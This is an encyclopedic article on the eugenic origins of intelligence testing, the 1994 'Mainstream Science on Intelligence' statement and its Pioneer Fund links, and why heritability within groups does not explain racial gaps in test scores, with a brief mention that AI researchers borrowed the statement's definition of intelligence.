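# Eugenics-linked sources in intelligence research and their use in writing on AI risk

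## Eugenics and the origins of intelligence testing

Eugenics is the doctrine and policy of improving a human population's heredity by influencing who reproduces or which embryos are born. The science of measuring intelligence developed alongside it, and the same people often worked on both. Decades later, researchers who wanted to build or forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's, needed a definition of intelligence and ways to measure it, and some took these from the older science. Some writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, have also drawn on that science's claims about heredity. Readers need to know what the early testers did, who paid them and what they wanted in order to judge this borrowing.

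### What the word covers

Francis Galton, an English polymath and cousin of Charles Darwin, coined "eugenics" in 1883 in *Inquiries into Human Faculty and Its Development*. He formed it from a Greek word for "well-born" as a short name for the science of improving stock in people, animals and plants. The science would study any influence that gave "the more suitable races or strains of blood" a better chance of prevailing over the rest. In 1904 he described eugenics more mildly, as dealing with "all influences that improve the inborn qualities of a race" (quoted in Hektoen International, 2019).

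Positive eugenics encourages people with valued traits to have children, while negative eugenics discourages or prevents other people from doing so. According to the Eugenics Archives, Caleb Saleeby, a British doctor who followed Galton, treated the two as one principle, which encouraged what he called "the parenthood of the worthy" and discouraged that of the unworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) gives American examples of both. Families competed for prizes at "Fitter Family" fairs, much as farmers showed livestock, while state authorities sterilised people whom they considered feeble-minded, insane, drunken or merely poor.

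Forms of eugenics also differ in who decides. In authoritarian eugenics the state decides, and it may use force. Nazi Germany went from marriage bans and forced sterilisation to mass murder. Liberal eugenics leaves parents free to choose whether to select or alter their offspring. Its defenders say that this removes what was wrong with the old programmes, and that the old science was also bad. Either form can be positive or negative. The Repository for Germinal Choice, a sperm bank that opened around 1980 to offer the sperm of Nobel laureates, practised positive eugenics without coercing anyone.

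Prenatal testing is harder to classify. No official compels parents to end a pregnancy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which 80 to 90 per cent of parents do so after a diagnosis of certain disorders. Philosophers still dispute whether this pattern of private choices should be called "eugenics", and the dispute matters because most readers take the word as a condemnation.

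### Galton's heirs, and Binet

Galton tried to measure what he hoped to breed. He believed that intelligence depended on sharp senses, as Minton (1998) explains in an introduction to Binet's work, so he tested how finely people could tell sensations apart. That idea failed. His statistics lasted much better. In 1888 Galton described "co-relation", the tendency of two measurements to vary together, and in 1896 his follower Karl Pearson gave it the form that statisticians still use:

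r = covariance of x and y ÷ (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

Pearson's correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. Pearson wanted it for the study of heredity, for instance to measure how closely sons resemble their fathers in height. In 1911 he became the first Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London, a chair Galton had endowed in his will.

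Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, applied correlation to mental abilities. In 1904 he reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and he attributed this to a single general factor, g. In 1912 he and Bernard Hart imagined requiring a minimum level of general intelligence for voting and, above all, for having children. Such ideas were common in the field. In *Values in Psychometrics*, Wijsen, Borsboom and Alexandrova (2021) name Galton, Spearman and the American Lewis Terman among the founders who put mental measurement to openly political use. In the eugenic version of that programme, test results would help decide whom society should encourage to have children.

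When Alfred Binet began developing his tests in Paris, France had just required public education for every child. Teachers needed to know which pupils would benefit from special classes, according to the encyclopedia entry *Binet, Alfred*. Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon tried many short tests on children and kept the ones that worked. *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) presents them in order of difficulty. In the first, the examiner moved a lighted match and watched whether the child's eyes followed it. In the fourth, the examiner held out a piece of chocolate and a white wooden cube of about the same size to see whether the child could tell food from wood by sight. No test required reading or writing, and an examination lasted 20 minutes at most. The examiner could then state how many years a child was ahead of or behind normal children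 of the same age.

Binet wanted to assess only the child's present state. He made no prognosis and left open whether the backwardness was "curable, or even improvable". He wrote that the scale ranked people and did not measure intelligence as a ruler measures length. In a 1909 passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he protested against the "brutal pessimism" of those who thought a person's intelligence was a fixed quantity. Like Galton, he believed that he could separate "natural intelligence" from schooling and test it alone, but he proposed to teach the children his scale identified as backward.

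### Goddard, Terman and the sterilisation laws

Henry Goddard, who directed research at an institution for the "feeble-minded" in Vineland, New Jersey, came across Binet's tests in 1908, as he recalls in his introduction to Binet and Simon's *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (1916). He soon used them for a different purpose from Binet's. Binet and Simon had designed lessons in attention and discipline so that backward pupils could "learn how to learn". Goddard wanted such children out of ordinary schools and in institutions, according to *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance*.

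Goddard also thought feeble-mindedness was hereditary. His best-known evidence was a family he called the Kallikaks, whom he traced from one soldier of the American Revolutionary War. He counted 480 descendants through a "feeble-minded" girl the soldier had met in a tavern, and classed 143 of them as feeble-minded. He counted 496 through the soldier's respectable wife and classed none of them as feeble-minded. The comparison cannot separate heredity from upbringing, because the two branches also passed down different homes, incomes and reputations. Worse, Goddard's fieldworkers diagnosed many of the dead from hearsay.

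Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, cited the Kallikak family as striking confirmation of what the tests had found. In 1916 he published the Stanford-Binet, a revision of Binet's scale that became the standard American test. In *The Uses of Intelligence Tests*, Terman (1916) predicted that testing would bring tens of thousands of "high-grade defectives" under society's surveillance, leading to "curtailing the reproduction of feeble-mindedness" and eliminating a great deal of crime and poverty. In the same chapter, he complained that poverty and neglect hide gifted children from their teachers, and asked schools to test for them too. According to a memoir on the website of the National Academy of Sciences (2024), Terman later gave less weight to heredity and more to environment, as scientific opinion shifted the same way.

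Indiana passed the first sterilisation statute in 1907, and about thirty states followed. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's statute and let the state sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in one of its institutions. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority that "three generations of imbeciles are enough." The evidence included Buck's result on the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, which gave her a mental age of nine. Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office in New York State, relied on that score in his written testimony, though he had never met her.

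Between 1907 and 1940, American institutions sterilised 18,552 people they had classed as insane, about half of them in California, according to *Can Psychiatry be Misused Again?*. That count excludes other groups, including people classed as "feeble-minded", the category in which intelligence tests mattered most. Historians usually put the total across all groups at more than 60,000 over the century. The practice officially ended only in the late 1970s.

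### The army tests and the Immigration Act of 1924

Almost every attack on early testing cites Goddard's figures from Ellis Island, the immigrant reception station in New York harbour. He classed 83 per cent of the Jews, 80 per cent of the Hungarians, 79 per cent of the Italians and 87 per cent of the Russians he tested there as feeble-minded. The figures are real, but *Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924* (Snyderman and Herrnstein, 1983) points out that he tested only 178 passengers, all from the cheapest class, after setting aside both the obviously normal and the obviously feeble-minded. Goddard said outright that he was not estimating rates for whole nationalities, and he thought a poor environment was a more likely cause of the low scores than heredity. Even so, he supposed that the true rates among such passengers would be only somewhat lower, which was a wild overestimate.

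During the First World War, psychologists under Robert Yerkes tested almost two million army recruits. Men who could read English took a written test called Alpha; the others took Beta, a set of pictures and puzzles that examiners explained in mime. Carl Brigham, a young Princeton psychologist who had worked on the project, used the results to compare immigrants in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923). He found that foreign-born men who had lived in the United States for more than twenty years scored as well as the native-born, and that recent arrivals scored worse.

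The natural explanation for higher scores among immigrants who had lived longer in America is that life there teaches people to do well on American tests, but Brigham rejected it. He argued that if better English were the cause, only Alpha scores should have risen with years of residence, but Beta scores had risen as much. This argument fails because familiarity with American schooling and customs could also raise Beta scores, as the army's own testers had noticed. Brigham nonetheless concluded that the earlier immigrants had been born more intelligent. He attributed the decline among later arrivals largely to a shift from "Nordic" to "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" peoples, racial types that he took from writers such as Madison Grant. At the end of his book, he wrote that immigration laws would bring only slight relief, and that the really important steps were those that would stop "the continued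 propagation of defective strains".

A year later Congress passed the Immigration Act of 1924. The 1921 law had capped yearly immigration from each country at 3 per cent of the people born there who were living in the United States in 1910. Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* records that the new law lowered the share to 2 per cent and moved the reference year back to 1890, before most southern and eastern Europeans had come.

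Scholars disagree about how much the tests influenced the Immigration Act of 1924. The psychologist Leon Kamin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that they played a large part, and Gould wrote that the debates in Congress "continually invoke the army data". Snyderman and Herrnstein searched the record and found very little evidence of this. None of the Act's 32 sections mentions intelligence. In more than 600 pages of floor debate, one congressman cited the army results once, and an opponent rebutted him the same day. No leading tester testified. When a restrictionist witness praised Brigham's book, the chairman of the Senate committee replied that the senators could not take the army scores "as a real test". According to Davis (1983), the historian Franz Samelson had raised a similar objection to Gould's claim in his review of Gould's book.

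Snyderman and Herrnstein have the better case on Congress, with some reservations. They admit that their search of the committee hearings was not exhaustive, and silence in a debate is weak evidence about what legislators had read. Herrnstein was also a prominent defender of intelligence testing. Their second thesis, that testers did not generally see their data as an argument for such restrictions, is weaker, because the profession was split. They quote many hostile reviews of Brigham, including one by Edwin Boring, who had helped to analyse the army data and thought that "the chances are that he is wrong". But they also quote Terman in 1922, asking for a minimum mental standard for immigrants and warning that the nation's "germ plasm" might deteriorate. Yerkes recommended Brigham's book to "our law-makers" in its foreword.

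Eugenics could reach Congress without test scores. Only six of the 206 pages in Laughlin's report to the House committee dealt with intelligence, and the committee's majority wanted to guarantee "racial homogeneity". *Eugenics and the Immigration Restriction Movement in the Progressive Era* (Miller, 2023) argues that a movement led by eugenicists brought about the restriction laws. According to Stoll's *How Professors Helped Slam Shut America's Door*, Daniel Okrent's history *The Guarded Gate* also treats racism as a substantial factor. These accounts are consistent with Snyderman and Herrnstein's findings if eugenicists helped pass the Act and used the tests only as minor evidence.

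Brigham retracted his conclusions in 1930, in "Intelligence Tests of Immigrant Groups". He now held that the army subtests did not all measure the same thing, so nobody should have added them into one score, and that a test in English could not fairly compare people who had not had an equal chance to learn the language. He called his own study "without foundation". By then he had also created the SAT, the American college admission test. Nautilus' *The Creator of the SAT Was an Infamous Eugenicist* recounts his career. Congress did not abolish the national-origins quota system until 1965.

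### IQ and heritability

The later disputes turn on two numbers. An IQ is a test score on a scale that gives the reference population a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − population mean) ÷ population standard deviation

About two-thirds of people therefore score between 85 and 115, and roughly one in 44 scores below 70. Terman had calculated IQ differently, by dividing mental age by actual age and multiplying by 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old scored 125. Binet's warning applies to both versions. Someone with an IQ of 120 ranks higher than someone with an IQ of 100, but is not a fifth more intelligent.

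Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in one population and its environment, that is associated with genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so their variance, which is the square of that, is 225. If genetic differences account for half of this variance (112.5) and environmental differences for the other half, heritability is 0.5. Now suppose that a reform of schools and nutrition makes childhoods more alike and halves the environmental part to 56.25. The total variance falls to 168.75 and heritability rises to 0.67, though nobody's genes have changed. (This calculation assumes that genes and environments vary independently, which they often do not in real families.) Heritability therefore describes a population under certain conditions. It does not measure how much of one person's intelligence comes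 from genes, and a high value does not mean that a trait cannot change.

### From the Pioneer Fund to *The Bell Curve*

In 1937 Wickliffe Draper, heir to a textile fortune, set up the Pioneer Fund, with Laughlin as its first president. Its charter provided for research into heredity and eugenics and for help with educating children descended mostly from white colonists. After the Second World War, the word "eugenics" became an embarrassment. Eugenics societies changed their names and softened their aims, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The Pioneer Fund kept operating, and in the last third of the century it paid for much of the research on race and intelligence.

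Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, became one of the Pioneer Fund's best-known grantees. In 1969 he had revived the argument over heredity and intelligence with a long article in the *Harvard Educational Review*, "How Much Can We Boost IQ and Scholastic Achievement?" Jensen put the heritability of IQ at about 0.8, judged that special schooling for poor children had failed, and thought it reasonable to suppose that genes played some part in the gap between the average scores of black and white Americans. He also asked whether welfare policies without eugenic foresight might genetically harm part of the population.

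High heritability within a group does not show that a gap between groups is genetic. The geneticist Richard Lewontin replied with an example in which a gardener sows two handfuls of seed from one mixed sack, one in rich soil and the other in poor. Because the soil is the same throughout each plot, the differences in height within a plot are entirely genetic, while the difference in average height between the plots is entirely due to the soil. A heritability of 0.8 among white Americans is therefore compatible with a gap between groups that has no genetic cause, and determining whether genes contribute to the gap would require other evidence.

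Richard Herrnstein, who co-wrote the 1983 article on immigration, published *The Bell Curve* with the political scientist Charles Murray in 1994. American Heritage's *Genes, Brains, and Bunk* (2025) summarizes the book's thesis, "surrounded by many hedgings", as the claim that intelligence is measurable and to a significant extent inherited, that black Americans score lower on average, and that efforts to raise their ability may therefore fail. In the dispute that followed, 52 professors signed "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", the 1994 statement from which some AI researchers later took a definition of intelligence.

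Historians have often described race science and eugenics as retreating after 1945 and then making a surprising return. In *Differential Minds*, Sohasky (2017) disputes the retreat and argues that they adapted and continued up to the work of Jensen, Herrnstein and Murray. The Pioneer Fund's unbroken record supports her argument on funding, but it does not show that everyone who wrote about heredity and IQ in those years had eugenic aims.

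### Four kinds of link

A source can be linked to eugenics in several ways, and its critics and defenders often have different ones in mind. Its author may have advocated eugenics, a eugenic body may have paid for the work, or the work may have served a eugenic purpose, such as picking out people for sterilisation. The claim itself may also be eugenic, as when Brigham wrote that the country must stop "defective strains" from reproducing. A work with any of these links counts here as a eugenics-linked source, but readers need to know which link it has.

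| Work | Author advocated eugenics | Eugenic body paid | Eugenic purpose | Eugenic claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation coefficient (1896) | Yes | No, his eugenic funding came later | Partly: he built it to study heredity | No |
| Fisher's analysis of variance (1918–1925) | Yes | In part | Mixed: human heredity, then crop trials | No |
| Binet's test (1905) | No | No | Not in Paris; yes in some American uses | No |

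Pearson was a eugenicist and developed his correlation formula to study eugenic questions, but the formula isn't specific to people. A meteorologist can use it to correlate rainfall and temperature. Pearson's choice of what to correlate and the conclusions he drew from high correlations deserve suspicion.

Ronald Fisher, the English statistician and geneticist, helped found a eugenics society at Cambridge as a student and later ran the Galton Laboratory, the eugenics laboratory at University College London. His 1918 paper on the resemblance between relatives introduced the term "variance" and divided it into parts by cause, which is the basis of the modern measure of heritability. Leonard Darwin, president of Britain's Eugenics Education Society, helped get it printed. Fisher then developed the analysis of variance at an agricultural research station, where he needed to separate the effects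 of fertiliser from differences in soil, but the same arithmetic applies to human families. He spent about a third of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) on human societies, arguing that civilisations decay because their abler classes have too few children. The soundness of his statistics is not evidence for this eugenic claim.

Binet's test had no eugenic link at its origin, but it did more direct harm than Pearson's formula because Terman's revision of it produced a score for Carrie Buck's file. Whether an instrument serves a eugenic purpose depends on each use, and can change from one user to the next. Psychometricians, who develop the mathematics of mental tests, face this issue daily. Jacqueline Meulman, a former president of their society, said in an interview for *Perspectives on Psychometrics* that she was "flabbergasted" by the field's past but still intrigued by its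 methods.

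## The 1994 statement "Mainstream Science on Intelligence"

On 13 December 1994 the *Wall Street Journal* printed 25 numbered conclusions about human intelligence, signed by 52 professors. In *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, the educational psychologist Linda Gottfredson (1994) presented them as the settled views of her field, to answer what she considered misinformation in the press. The journal *Intelligence* reprinted the statement in 1997 with her account of how she had put it together. The definition that AI researchers borrowed is point 1, and the other 24 points deal with tests, heredity, race and policy.

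### How Gottfredson gathered the signatures

In the autumn of 1994, the argument over *The Bell Curve* was at its height. Gottfredson thought that many of the book's critics were spreading false ideas about intelligence research, and she offered the *Wall Street Journal* an essay. David Brooks, who edited the paper's opinion features, did not want an essay but said he would consider a short statement signed by 10 to 15 experts if it reached him within two weeks.

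She wrote a draft in a few days and faxed it to half a dozen leading researchers for corrections. Meanwhile she drew up a list of people to invite, taking names from the fellows of several divisions of the American Psychological Association, the editorial board of *Intelligence*, the contents pages of the field's books and journals, and colleagues' suggestions. Early the next week she and an assistant began faxing invitations, with a deadline of five o'clock that Friday. Invitees could not change the wording, and she did not tell them whom else she had invited or who had already signed.

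Gottfredson sent 131 invitations and had 100 replies by the deadline. Fifty-two signed and 48 declined. Of those who declined, 7 thought that the statement did not represent the mainstream, 11 did not know enough to say, and 30 had other reasons. Her table lists the remaining 31 as "not located before deadline", and she explains that many scholars were unavailable that week. The Southern Poverty Law Center, an American advocacy group that tracks extremists, reports instead in its profile *Linda Gottfredson* that these 31 "ignored the letter". It gives no evidence for this, and some of the 31 may never have seen the fax.

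Besides the 11 who did not know enough, 37 people refused to sign, and Gottfredson sorted them by the main reason each gave. Eleven disagreed with the content, including four who rejected the concept of general intelligence. Six objected only to the presentation, such as its lack of qualifications or its publication in a newspaper. Four feared for their jobs or projects, four did not want to be associated with the statement or its likely signatories, and two did not want to sign "at this time". Ten gave no explanation.

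Signatories therefore outnumbered open dissenters by nearly five to one. That is some evidence of wide agreement among the people on Gottfredson's list, but she chose the list herself, and a single yes-or-no answer to 25 claims is weak evidence of what someone thought about any one of them. She also concluded that over a third of those who declined had shown reluctance to speak freely. That fraction fits the 27 people who gave a reason, ten of whom mentioned risk, unwelcome company or bad timing, but those ten are only about a fifth of all 48 who declined.

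### The 25 points

Point 1 defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas and learning from experience. The signatories describe it as an ability to understand one's surroundings, or "catching on", that is broader than book learning or skill at taking tests.

The next five points concern measurement. The signatories say that intelligence tests measure this capability well, and that tests using words and tests using shapes measure the same thing. They also say that scores follow a bell curve, that the tests do not measure creativity, character or personality, and that the tests predict equally accurately for all native English-speaking Americans, whatever their race or class. In point 6 they admit that scientists still know little about the brain processes involved.

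Points 7 and 8 compare the IQs of racial and ethnic groups. The signatories say that people from every group are found at every IQ level and that the groups' distributions overlap considerably. They put the average at roughly 100 for white Americans and 85 for black Americans, with Hispanic Americans about midway between. They put the averages for Jews and East Asians somewhat above 100 but give no exact figure. Points 9 to 13 cover the practical importance of IQ. The signatories consider it strongly related to success in education and military training, but only modestly related to obeying the law. They add that a high IQ helps more in complex jobs than in routine ones and does not guarantee success.

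In points 14 to 18 the signatories discuss differences among members of the same group. They report heritability estimates between 0.4 and 0.8, and say that members of one family differ by about 12 IQ points on average. (Two people picked at random from the whole population differ by about 17.) They deny that anyone is born with a fixed IQ, but think nobody yet knows how to raise a low IQ permanently. They also point out that a genetic cause does not make a condition untreatable, giving the examples of poor vision and phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that doctors treat with a special diet.

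Points 19 to 24 return to race. The signatories see no persuasive evidence that the groups' averages are converging, and they write that black students from prosperous families score no higher on average than white students from poor ones. They write in point 22 that there is "no definitive answer" to why the gaps exist. They call it wrong to assume that the causes of differences between individuals within a group must also explain differences between groups. They add that most experts believe environment matters here, "but that genetics could be involved too". In point 24 they concede that the racial categories rely on self-description and mix social and biological distinctions to an unclear degree.

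According to point 25, the findings "neither dictate nor preclude" any policy, because they cannot determine a society's goals, though they can help people estimate whether a policy will work and what side effects it will have.

### Taking the definition alone

A reader can accept the definition in point 1 and reject points 7, 8 and 22. The definition doesn't mention race, heredity or test scores. The signatories don't connect "intelligence, so defined" with IQ tests until point 2, and the group averages are averages of those test scores. Someone who thinks the tests measure the capability badly can therefore keep the definition and reject everything that depends on measurement. The averages don't depend on the definition either, and would be the same if psychologists defined intelligence as speed of learning or refused to define it.

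However, Point 1 describes intelligence as one "very general" capability, which is disputed. People have long argued about whether mental ability is one thing or several, and four invitees refused to sign because they rejected general intelligence. Anyone who uses the definition also adopts this assumption, but it concerns how a mind works and has no bearing on who should have children.

None of the statement's 25 points proposes a eugenic policy, such as encouraging some people to have more children or others fewer. Gottfredson did argue about policy elsewhere, which point 25 does not rule out. She recounts her public campaign against "race-norming", the practice of scoring job applicants' tests separately by race, in an interview with Wainer and Robinson (2009) in *Profiles in Research*. Congress banned the practice in 1991. The Southern Poverty Law Center considers the disclaimer in point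 25 hollow because, in its view, she has spent much of her career arguing that innate differences doom attempts to reduce racial inequality. That is a reason to read her policy writings critically, but it does not make point 25 false. Someone who accepted every number in the statement could still favour more help for children with low scores.

### The signatories and their critics

Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association, had declined to sign. In an article published in 1996, after his death, he counted only ten of the 52 signatories as measurement experts and named two prominent psychologists, Lee Cronbach and Robert Sternberg, who had also refused. His count covers only expertise in measurement, whereas Gottfredson had described the signatories as experts in "intelligence and allied fields", and a behaviour geneticist can know a great deal about intelligence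 without being an expert on tests. The Southern Poverty Law Center makes the stronger claim that some signatories had no relevant qualifications, giving as examples the ecologist Garrett Hardin and the anthropologist Vincent Sarich.

Campbell also objected to the order of the points, which he thought suggested, intentionally or not, that the gap between black and white Americans was genetic. The statement says in point 14 that IQ is highly heritable, in point 21 that heredity matters within every group, and in point 23 that social class does not explain the gap. Point 22 explicitly warns against the conclusion these points seem to support, but the warning comes late and ends by leaving the genetic explanation open. Campbell also criticized point 23 for treating families as comparable when their schooling differed in quality.

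The Southern Poverty Law Center counts at least 20 signatories who received grants from the Pioneer Fund, Draper's eugenic foundation. They include one of the Fund's directors, R. Travis Osborne, and two of its future presidents, J. Philippe Rushton and Richard Lynn. The Center reports that Gottfredson received hundreds of thousands of dollars from the Fund. It also counts at least ten signatories who openly promoted eugenics, including Raymond Cattell, who it says tried to found a religion on eugenic principles.

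These counts make the statement a eugenics-linked source through some of its signatories and the funding of their other research. The statement itself makes no eugenic claim, and its declared purpose was to answer press coverage of a book. Neither Gottfredson's history of the statement nor the Center's profile of her mentions Pioneer money for the statement itself, which took little more than a week of faxes and telephone calls. However, the signatories are a poor sample of independent opinion, because at least 20 of the 52 had received support from the same small foundation.

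Gottfredson defends both the Fund and the statement. She told Wainer and Robinson that she and two colleagues had investigated the charges against the Fund for months and that "none of them held up". She credits it with supporting good scholars who could not find money elsewhere, among them Thomas Bouchard, who studied identical twins raised apart. The University of Delaware blocked her Pioneer grants in 1990, and the following year a national arbitrator ruled that this violated her academic freedom. The ruling protected her right to take the money but did not settle what the Fund was for. The Fund's charter, which provides for research into eugenics, is better evidence on that question. Wainer and Robinson introduced her with a comparison to Galileo, and the Southern Poverty Law Center writes as her opponent, so neither is a neutral source.

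Robert Plomin, a behaviour geneticist who signed the statement, said in a 2015 interview that he regretted signing only to the extent that it distracted from his research. He still thought that "the basic facts are there", but he called some of Herrnstein and Murray's interpretations "quite bizarre". Signing the statement therefore did not necessarily mean endorsing *The Bell Curve*. The psychologist Ian Deary remarked in 2001 that the *Wall Street Journal* "is an odd place for such a document" and that readers might see the signatories as one-sided. Newspapers publish claims without the usual review by other scientists, and Gottfredson had also made sure that the newspaper would not edit a word.

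### The 1996 task force report

In November 1994, a few weeks before Gottfredson's statement appeared, the American Psychological Association's Board of Scientific Affairs also responded to *The Bell Curve*, voting unanimously to commission a report that all sides could use. Ulric Neisser of Emory University chaired the task force of eleven, which included three people who signed the statement and one, Sternberg, who had refused. The members circulated and revised drafts until everyone could support the text. *Intelligence* (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1996), which shares its short title with the journal, covered much of the same ground as Gottfredson's statement in about twenty pages of argument.

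| Question | The 1994 statement | The 1996 report |
|---|---|---|
| What is intelligence? | One very general capability | No definition has won universal assent |
| Are the tests biased? | Not against native English-speaking Americans | Not as predictors of black Americans' school and college results |
| How heritable is IQ? | 0.4 to 0.8 | About 0.45 in childhood and 0.75 in adulthood |
| Do East Asians score higher than whites? | Somewhat | Chinese and Japanese American children averaged 97 or 98 |
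| Is the black-white gap closing? | No persuasive evidence | Possibly, but not yet established |
| What causes that gap? | Unknown; genetics could be involved | Unknown; the little direct evidence does not support genetics |

Gottfredson wrote that the report's conclusions "only reinforce" the claim that her statement was mainstream. She is right about most of the statement's claims about testing and individual differences. The task force agreed that scores predict school performance fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.5 with grades, and that black students do not earn better grades than their scores predict. But it added a distinction missing from the statement, that a test can predict without bias and still reflect the results of an unequal society, in which black Americans had lower incomes, worse health care and more trouble with the law.

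The two documents differ on race more than she acknowledges. Neisser and colleagues cited several studies since 1980 in which the gap between black and white children was under ten points. In mathematics, the gap among 17-year-olds had shrunk from 1.1 standard deviations in 1978 to 0.65 in 1990. They also noted that IQ was a poor predictor of careers for some groups. The share of Chinese Americans in professional, technical and managerial jobs would have implied an average IQ of almost 120, but their actual average was slightly below 100.

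The task force did not think that poverty alone explained the gap between black and white Americans, because the gap remained when researchers compared families of similar income and education. It gave more attention to discrimination and to what the anthropologist John Ogbu called caste-like minorities, people born into a group whose members expect few rewards for effort. Such groups do worse at school in many countries, even where they look like the majority. The task force thought this explanation was plausible but lacked direct evidence, and it found even less support for a genetic explanation. At the end, its members called the "confident tone" of most of the debate "clearly out of place".

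Writers could also have taken a general description of intelligence from this report. It opens with a description of how people differ in their ability to understand complex ideas, adapt to their surroundings, learn from experience, reason and overcome obstacles by thinking. This largely overlaps with Gottfredson's point 1, but the task force did not commit to a single underlying capability. It noted that two dozen theorists, when asked to define intelligence, had given two dozen somewhat different definitions.

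### From differences within groups to gaps between them

The most consequential mistake a reader can make with the statement is to combine the heritability in point 14 with the averages in point 8 and conclude that the gap between those averages is largely genetic. Lewontin exposed the error with his example of two plots of seed, and an example with IQ scores illustrates it numerically.

Heritability can be high within two groups even when the whole gap between them is environmental. Suppose groups A and B have the same distribution of genes and the same average IQ of 100. In each group, genetic differences contribute 180 to the variance of IQ scores and environmental differences contribute 45. The total variance is 225, which gives the usual standard deviation of 15, and heritability is 180 ÷ 225 = 0.8. If everyone in B instead grew up under a handicap that nobody in A suffers, and it lowered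 every score in B by 15 points, the average in B would be 85. Because every score would fall by the same amount, the differences among the members of B would not change, so the variance there would still be 225 and heritability would still be 0.8.

Schraiber and Edge (2024), in *Heritability within groups is uninformative about differences among groups*, proved that this result is general. For two groups, they write the "between-group heritability" as follows:

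between-group heritability = (genetic difference)² ÷ (genetic difference + environmental difference)²

The formula does not include heritability within the groups. Each row below splits the same 15-point gap differently. A negative number means genes alone would have given B the higher average.

| Genetic part of the gap | Environmental part | Heritability within each group | Between-group heritability |
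|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| −5 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| −15 | 30 | 0.8 | 1 |

All five cases fit the same observed scores and the same heritability of 0.8. Even knowing the between-group heritability would not show which group's genes favoured higher scores, since the last two rows have the same value for opposite situations. If the genetic part were −20 and the environmental part 35, the "heritability" would be about 1.8, which is too large to be a share.

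Some behaviour geneticists had thought that Lewontin's case was a freak. John DeFries derived an equation that seems to link the two heritabilities, and Jensen cited it repeatedly:

between-group heritability ≈ within-group heritability × r(1 − t) ÷ t(1 − r)

Here t is the share of the variation in scores that lies between the groups, and r is the share of the genetic variation that lies between them. If A and B are equally large, t is 0.2. The equation then gives 0 if r is 0, and 1 if r is about 0.24. The result therefore depends on r, which nobody can estimate without controlling the environment, and which merely restates the genetic difference in dispute. Fuerst and Warne call Schraiber and Edge's title misleading in *When heritability within groups is informative about differences among groups*, a comment that the journal declined to publish. The proof is narrower than the title, because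 it concerns what can be inferred from heritability within groups without further information or assumptions. Adding an assumption about the environment may allow a conclusion about the gap, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

A more cautious argument is that high heritability makes a genetic gap more likely without proving it. In the example, the environmental differences within each group have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, so a 15-point handicap is more than twice that. If B suffered only from more of the same disadvantages that vary within A, its typical member would need a worse environment than almost 99 per cent of A, which sounds implausible. But a handicap that affects everyone in one group and nobody in the other, as racial discrimination may, adds nothing to the variation within either, so the comparison does not limit its size. Neisser and colleagues concluded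 that the matter depended on judging how different black and white Americans' lives really were, and they saw no scientific answer to that question.

Average IQ scores rose by more than 15 points in about fifty years, a change known as the Flynn effect after James Flynn. Genes cannot have changed that much in two generations, so the environment must have raised the scores of whole populations by a full standard deviation, even though heritability within them was high. The causes remain uncertain. The Flynn effect refutes the claim that environments cannot produce a gap as large as the one between black and white Americans, but it does not prove that this gap has an environmental cause.

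Whether *The Bell Curve* committed the fallacy is disputed. The philosopher Ned Block argues in *How heritability misleads about race* that the book's case for a genetic racial gap owes its persuasiveness to confusion about heritability. The task force, however, cited the book as an example of how widely people now understood that heritability within a group need not explain a gap between groups. Point 22 of the 1994 statement gives the same warning, so Gottfredson and her co-signers understood it too.

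### What geneticists can say now

In a 1976 resolution, which Provine (1986) quotes, the Genetics Society of America found "no convincing evidence" for or against an appreciable genetic difference in intelligence between races. Lala and Feldman (2024) go further in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*. They write that no scientific evidence supports the claims of Jensen, Herrnstein, Murray and others that races differ substantially in genes for intelligence, and they think that differences in schooling, nutrition, health and similar conditions best explain the gaps in test scores. Marcus Feldman is an expert on the dispute but also a party to it, having argued against Jensen's position since the 1970s.

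There are few direct tests of a genetic explanation. The task force cited a study of children whom American soldiers had fathered in Germany after the Second World War. Those with black fathers and those with white fathers had the same average scores. It also cited studies that used blood groups to estimate individual black Americans' African ancestry and found no significant correlation with IQ. Both results count against a genetic explanation, though neither is decisive. The army had screened its recruits, so the fathers did not represent either population. Schraiber and Edge show that ancestry studies have a deeper problem, because a person's ancestry can affect how others treat them, for example through skin colour. A correlation between ancestry and scores therefore mixes genetic and environmental effects. By the same reasoning, the two effects could in principle cancel out and leave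 no correlation.

Since then, researchers have read the DNA of millions of people, but this has not settled the question, as some hoped it would. A polygenic score predicts a trait by summing the effects of many genetic variants. According to Lala and Feldman, the best-known score for length of education, which came from 1.1 million people of European ancestry, explained 11 to 13 per cent of the variation in that group but only 1.6 per cent among African Americans. A score whose accuracy differs this much between groups cannot show which group has the higher genetic average. Even among people of European ancestry, it partly reflects upbringing, because parents who pass on the variants also provide the home. The researchers who built the score warned against treating it as a measure of genetic endowment.

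Estimates of heritability have also become less certain. Lala and Feldman report that the usual range for IQ, 0.5 to 0.8, drops to between 0.29 and 0.42 in models that allow parents to pass on both culture and genes. These figures depend on how a model represents that transmission, so they are not a final correction to point 14, but they do undermine its claim that most estimates show genes playing a larger part than environment. Heritability within a group, whether 0.3 or 0.8, does not show what causes the gap between groups.

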